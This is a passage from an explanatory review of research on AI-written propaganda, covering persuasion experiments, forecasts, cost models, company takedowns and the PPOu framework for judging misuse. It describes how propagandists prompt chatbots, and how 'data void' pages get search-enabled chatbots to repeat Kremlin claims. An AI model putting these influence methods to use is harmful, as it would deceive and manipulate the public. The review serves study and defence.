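The topics also changed. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero when an article is about a single topic and rises as the topics become more evenly mixed. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48. Because the average is taken article by article, this mainly shows that individual articles mixed more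 topics. The researchers interpret it as a wider range of coverage, but the wider set of sources is better evidence for that. The site also gave more space to guns and crime, even after the researchers allowed for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

To measure persuasion, the team largely copied Goldstein's design. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but not significantly, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. Since the older articles were mostly copied from other outlets, AI rewriting was about as persuasive as text that people had written for a real audience.

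Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else at the operation changed in the same month, such as its staff or budget, or that the shift in topics was an accident. They also think most of the site's content was there to make it look like a real newspaper when it published an invented story. If so, the AI articles only had to look normal, without persuading anyone, which is close to what Stafford had predicted.

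The operators soon built similar sites, and later ones may not have depended on OpenAI. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines French articles from CopyCop, a network of pro-Russian news-style websites, and concludes that Llama 3-family models most likely wrote them. Anyone can download these models from Meta and run them privately, so no company can close the propagandist's account.

### Newer models

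Most recent experiments test chatbots that argue with people, which GPT-3's articles could not do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises several studies in which AI changed people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans did. The studies usually measured this by comparing what people said they believed before and after.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. In a second experiment that November, which covered newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average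 effect (18.7 points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8). Some of the chatbots' advantage over the videos may come from time and attention, since the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) partly answers Stafford's question about whether people would do anything as a result. The researchers had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted people as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. People who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first study, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who chatted about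 something neutral.

The chatbots that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their views but the least effective of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. The chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed, but mainly got signatures from people who already agreed. With so few versions to compare, and all eight strategies getting similar numbers of signatures, these comparisons could have missed a moderate link. Still, the result is a problem for experiments like Goldstein's that measure only agreement, and it fits the Nigerian survey, in which belief and willingness to act also diverged.

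Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants and doubt that anyone could easily get so much attention outside a survey. They suspect that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion is getting people to engage at all. A better model does not remove that obstacle for a fake account with no followers.

### Do labels help?

Goldstein and colleagues had suggested testing whether labels protect readers from misleading AI content. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, who thank Goldstein for feedback, tested labels on ordinary policy arguments. They showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some respondents were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had written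 it, and the rest saw no label.

The messages moved support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone believed the AI label, but the effects of AI-labelled and unlabelled messages differed by only 0.11 points, and the margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two points. Older people responded less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written. The word "expert" in the AI label may have made those messages more persuasive. The researchers had corrected any factual errors, so a label might reduce the effect of a crude falsehood more. Labelling would also depend on propagandists agreeing to do it.

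Labels that name a country may not help much either. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) had 403 Americans debate a chatbot introduced as either American or Chinese. People trusted the supposedly Chinese one less at first but still took on its arguments. The sample is small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of nationality. In Goldstein's thesis, the country behind an operation mattered a great deal to Americans, but he measured their reactions to the operation and its sponsor. People can resent a foreign government for trying to influence them and still believe some of what it told them.

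## Forecasts of AI propaganda and ways to judge misuse

These experiments tested particular messages from particular models, but Goldstein had also tried to forecast how language models would change influence operations as a whole, when there was little to observe. In October 2021 he and his collaborators held a two-day workshop for 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy, then spent months developing the ideas into a report, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). They stressed that they were describing possibilities and did not speak for the workshop participants.

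### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and his co-authors organised their predictions using a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread.

Goldstein and his co-authors expected cheaper text to attract new actors and to give propaganda-for-hire firms an advantage. Part of their evidence was a 2019 case in which a Harvard medical student used GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, to write public comments on a change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. Volunteers could not tell these comments from human ones. If one student could do this, political operators probably could too.

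On behaviour, they thought campaigns would grow and familiar tactics, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it on others, would get cheaper. New tactics might also appear, including chatbots that argue with people one at a time. The content would read more like a native speaker's writing, and it would be harder to detect because a model can word every post differently.

The researchers were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but much less sure how they would use them. They listed several unknowns:

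- which abilities would emerge as a side effect of ordinary AI research
- whether models built specially for influence would beat general ones
- how much governments and others would invest
- whether states or industries would develop norms against AI propaganda
- when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public

ChatGPT largely settled the last of these about two months before the report came out. The researchers had good reason to think it mattered, because AI-generated profile pictures had become common in influence operations after websites began offering them to anyone. Propagandists might never have used them otherwise.

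The prospects for a norm against AI propaganda look worse. Goldstein and colleagues imagined a coalition of states agreeing not to use language models for propaganda, and pointed to the norms that have restrained the use of nuclear weapons and mercenaries. But Biddle (2025) reported in *Pentagon Document* that the United States was interested in acquiring AI technology for propaganda campaigns overseas. One document doesn't prove that a government has run such a campaign, but a country seeking the technology for propaganda is unlikely to lead a coalition against that use.

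### Four places to intervene

A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that might believe it. Goldstein and colleagues looked for ways to interfere with all four. The table gives one example for each.

| Stage | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Model design | Developers train models to stick to the facts | Much propaganda is slanted or impossible to disprove, and a more truthful model may be more persuasive |
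| Model access | AI companies restrict who can use their models and for what | Propagandists can switch to a less strict company or a model that anyone can download |
| Distribution | Platforms make users prove that they are human | This threatens anonymity, operators can hire people to pass the test, and passing may make a fake account more credible |
| Audience belief | Institutions teach people to judge what they read | People may start to distrust genuine information too |

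They assessed each measure for technical feasibility, social feasibility, possible harm and likely impact. They did not endorse any of the measures or say which were worth trying and which to ignore. That was reasonable given the evidence, but it left officials without an order of priority.

OpenAI staff co-wrote the report, and the researchers acknowledged that working for AI developers may have biased some of them. They said the most reliable safeguard would be not to build large language models at all, but set the idea aside because a complete stop was extremely unlikely. They were right that it was unlikely, but the conclusion also suited OpenAI, which builds the models. They also gave serious attention to government controls on AI chips and training data, even though these could have hurt OpenAI's business.

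### What a propagandist saves

The report's authors thought AI would probably be cheaper than human writers for some campaigns. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser worked out by how much. He assumed that a person would check everything the model wrote. Suppose that person can review α posts in the time it takes to write one, and that a share p of the model's posts are usable. Computing costs are small, so AI is cheaper roughly when

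α > 1/p.

If someone can review four posts in the time it takes to write one, the model saves money once more than a quarter of its posts are usable.

Musser used press reports of wages and workloads at Russian troll factories to estimate that a post written by hand costs about $0.44 on average. He was much less certain about α and tried values from 2 to 10. His main result was that a model saves money if only about 25% of its output is usable, and that a very reliable one could cut the cost of writing by up to 70%. He also found that monitoring by AI companies does little to raise a propagandist's costs when a downloadable model is available. Even states that run many large operations would probably not save money by training their own models.

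At $0.44 each, a million posts cost $440,000, so a 70% saving is about $308,000. That would matter to a small firm but hardly to a government. It fits the prediction that AI would bring in new actors better than the fear that it would transform what large states can do. Musser counted only the cost of writing. Maintaining fake accounts and finding an audience may cost more, and a language model that only writes posts doesn't make either much cheaper.

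### What propagandists have done since

AI companies now provide much of the evidence on how propagandists use their models. In its first report on covert influence operations, in May 2024, OpenAI described five operations and rated none above level two on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads.

In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a more ambitious operation, in which a group in Russia had used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", supposedly a community of experts based in Israel. Jessica Brandt describes it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The institute's website had research papers, many apparently copied, and an index of national sovereignty favorable to Russia. It also listed at least three current and former Council experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. The operators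 asked ChatGPT for posts, mostly in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writers were Russian. They also tried to place invented papers by invented authors on real academic websites.

Propagandists also use chatbots to plan. DiResta reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in bulk. Bezhan reports in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* that Anthropic said it had disrupted Iran's attempts to spread propaganda and to spy on dissidents and ethnic minorities. US officials worried that Russia, China and Iran would plan operations against the November 2026 midterms in the same way, but Drozdiak (2026) wrote in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*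 that it was not clear they were doing so. None of the 2023 report's main predictions was about planning.

The prediction about outsourcing has held up better. Leaked documents suggest that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Orr Bueno (2026), in *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching*, describes how a marketing firm set up a fake American think tank for Israel's government. Over 100 reports appeared on its site within about a week, which suggests AI use but doesn't prove it. However, governments were already hiring such firms before language models were available, so AI may have had little effect on the choice to outsource.

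The prediction that AI would make propaganda harder to discover was only partly right. ChatGPT removed the language mistakes that used to give foreign operators away, but it also let an American company, OpenAI, see their requests. OpenAI shared information with Meta, which then acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram. The 2023 report had proposed this kind of cooperation. Such cooperation does not work against propagandists who run a downloaded model on their own computers, as CopyCop's operators probably did.

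All this is good evidence that AI makes propaganda cheaper and easier to produce. Evidence of wider reach is more mixed. Most of the Burke Institute posts got few views, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of level three, meaning it appeared on several platforms with some signs of reaching real people. That rating is higher than any in the first report, but two reports are too few to establish a trend. Brandt concludes that AI is speeding up foreign influence operations without completely revolutionising them.

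Chatbots may offer propagandists a better route to an audience, because a false claim in a chatbot's answer, like the one about James Talarico, reaches people who have never seen the propagandist's website. Goldstein and colleagues had warned that propagandists might manipulate other people's chatbots, citing Tay, a Microsoft bot from 2016, and research on ways to tamper with a model. A simpler method is now causing concern. Propagandists publish pages on subjects that few others cover, and chatbots find them when searching the web. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, commissioned a test of two models. According to GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. The researchers chose topics with little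 or no mainstream coverage, so these figures do not measure how often the models err on ordinary questions.

Researchers at Clemson University studied another kind of reach by tracking how invented stories about President Zelenskyy from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516 moved through social media and into Google searches. Jackson and Hendrix introduce the study by saying that Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. Someone who searches for a story has noticed it, but may be checking whether it is false.

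None of these cases shows that AI propaganda changed public opinion.

### The PPOu framework

By 2024, people were citing the misuse of AI as a reason to regulate it, keep models closed, or stop building more capable ones. To help judge such claims, Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, proposed considering a malicious use of AI in three stages: plausibility (whether an AI system can do it at all), performance (how well the system does it), and observed use (whether people use the system that way in practice). CSET later issued the framework as a policy brief.

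Testers can study the plausibility of misuse before a company releases a model, usually by red-teaming, in which people act like attackers and try to get the system to do something harmful. One success or near-success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible, but a failure is harder to interpret because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked. In one study, a model did better when researchers began the prompt with "Take a deep breath". Company staff may also have reasons not to test thoroughly, and outside testers may have to sign agreements not to speak publicly.

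Performance tests measure whether a system is good enough for a bad actor to bother using. Researchers can use standard benchmarks, run experiments, or compare the system with tools that people already have. That comparison is easy to forget: in 2023, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise did not test whether the chatbot was more useful than Google. Some experiments can take place in the real world. When researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, the legislators answered AI-written letters only a few per cent less often than human-written ones. Other experiments would be unethical, such as giving a new model to a Russian troll factory to see how well it performs.

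Evidence at the observed-use stage comes from company monitoring, journalists, open-source investigators and incident databases. It shows who is misusing a system, for what, and how often, and it can correct bad guesses. For example, American officials in the 1980s feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the real problem turned out to be criminals using encryption to hide. But researchers see only the misuse that somebody catches, which may be unlike the rest. Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party was checking whether AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse.

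The use of GPT-3 to write propaganda articles meets the tests of plausibility, performance and observed use. Anyone could establish plausibility by asking GPT-3 for an article with a false claim about drone strikes. Goldstein's survey experiment tested performance and found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda, while Musser's model suggested that such text would be cheaper. Evidence of actual use came in 2023, when DC Weekly's operators accidentally published notes that named GPT-3.

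It is much less clear whether AI propaganda can change public opinion, because the experiment measured only survey answers given right after reading. Some of the disagreement about AI propaganda comes from treating evidence of another effect as evidence that it changes public opinion.

The framework also works only for uses that somebody has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry admit this, and the Iranian planning documents illustrate it. Now that companies have seen propagandists use chatbots to plan, researchers could test how well chatbots do it, for example by comparing a chatbot's plan with an experienced propagandist's.

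### Is the threat overstated?

There is a strong case that people exaggerate the threat from foreign propaganda. Most of the fake accounts that Goldstein studied had almost no audience. Besides the study of the 2016 election by Eady and colleagues, the 2023 report cites research by Christopher Bail's team, which found that interacting with Russian troll accounts in late 2017 had no substantial effect on Twitter users' political attitudes. Human-written propaganda was already cheap, which limits how much money AI can save. Many commentators worry more about domestic campaigns than foreign ones. Institutions also have reasons to exaggerate, since intelligence agencies have inflated the effects of their own operations to gain influence within government.

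Goldstein accepts much of this. He and his colleagues wrote that they wanted to avoid "threat inflation", and they reported the evidence against large effects. Their main reply is that clicks and shares are poor measures of influence, and that some operations have clearly had consequences. In 2016, Russian trolls used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans believed it. An operation can also succeed by distracting people from a subject, or by making them doubt everything they read.

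The Houston case is convincing because the protests would not have happened without the trolls. The HIV example is weaker because Black Americans had their own reasons to distrust government doctors, and a survey can't establish how many of them got the idea from Soviet propaganda. The argument about trust is the hardest to test because, under it, a campaign can do harm even if nobody believes its message. Together these points show that foreign propaganda sometimes matters, but not that AI has made it matter more.

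### Policy positions

Most of Goldstein's recommendations are about finding out how propagandists use AI and accurately informing the public. With Lohn, he wrote *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations* (2023), a *Lawfare* article on how hard it is to detect AI text in a campaign. Software can look for statistical patterns, but social media posts are too short to contain many, and propagandists can adjust a model to make its word choice less predictable. In his work with Sastry, Goldstein looks to other evidence, including company records, leaked chat logs and interviews with the people involved.

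In *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024), written for the Brennan Center, he and Lohn addressed the opposite problem, people who dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated. Public warnings about AI could encourage this. The 2023 report cautions that people who hear that any account could be a bot may use this as an excuse to ignore arguments they dislike.

Goldstein and DiResta discussed OpenAI's first report in *Propagandists are using AI too—and companies need to be open about it* (2024), an *MIT Technology Review* article that called for AI companies to be open about misuse. Brandt reached a similar conclusion from the Burke Institute case. She wants AI companies to publish regular threat reports, as social media companies learned to do, so that other companies can act on them and researchers have leads to follow.

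Goldstein thinks AI companies need outside oversight. In *The PPOu Framework*, he and Sastry suggest that an independent body could oversee red-teaming, and that outside auditors might work on site at the companies or use their private testing tools. They also cite a proposal to protect good-faith researchers from legal action and from losing their accounts. Auditors inside a company can't see what people do with a model after downloading it, so journalists and outside researchers, like those who used to work at SIO, have to investigate misuse of downloaded models.
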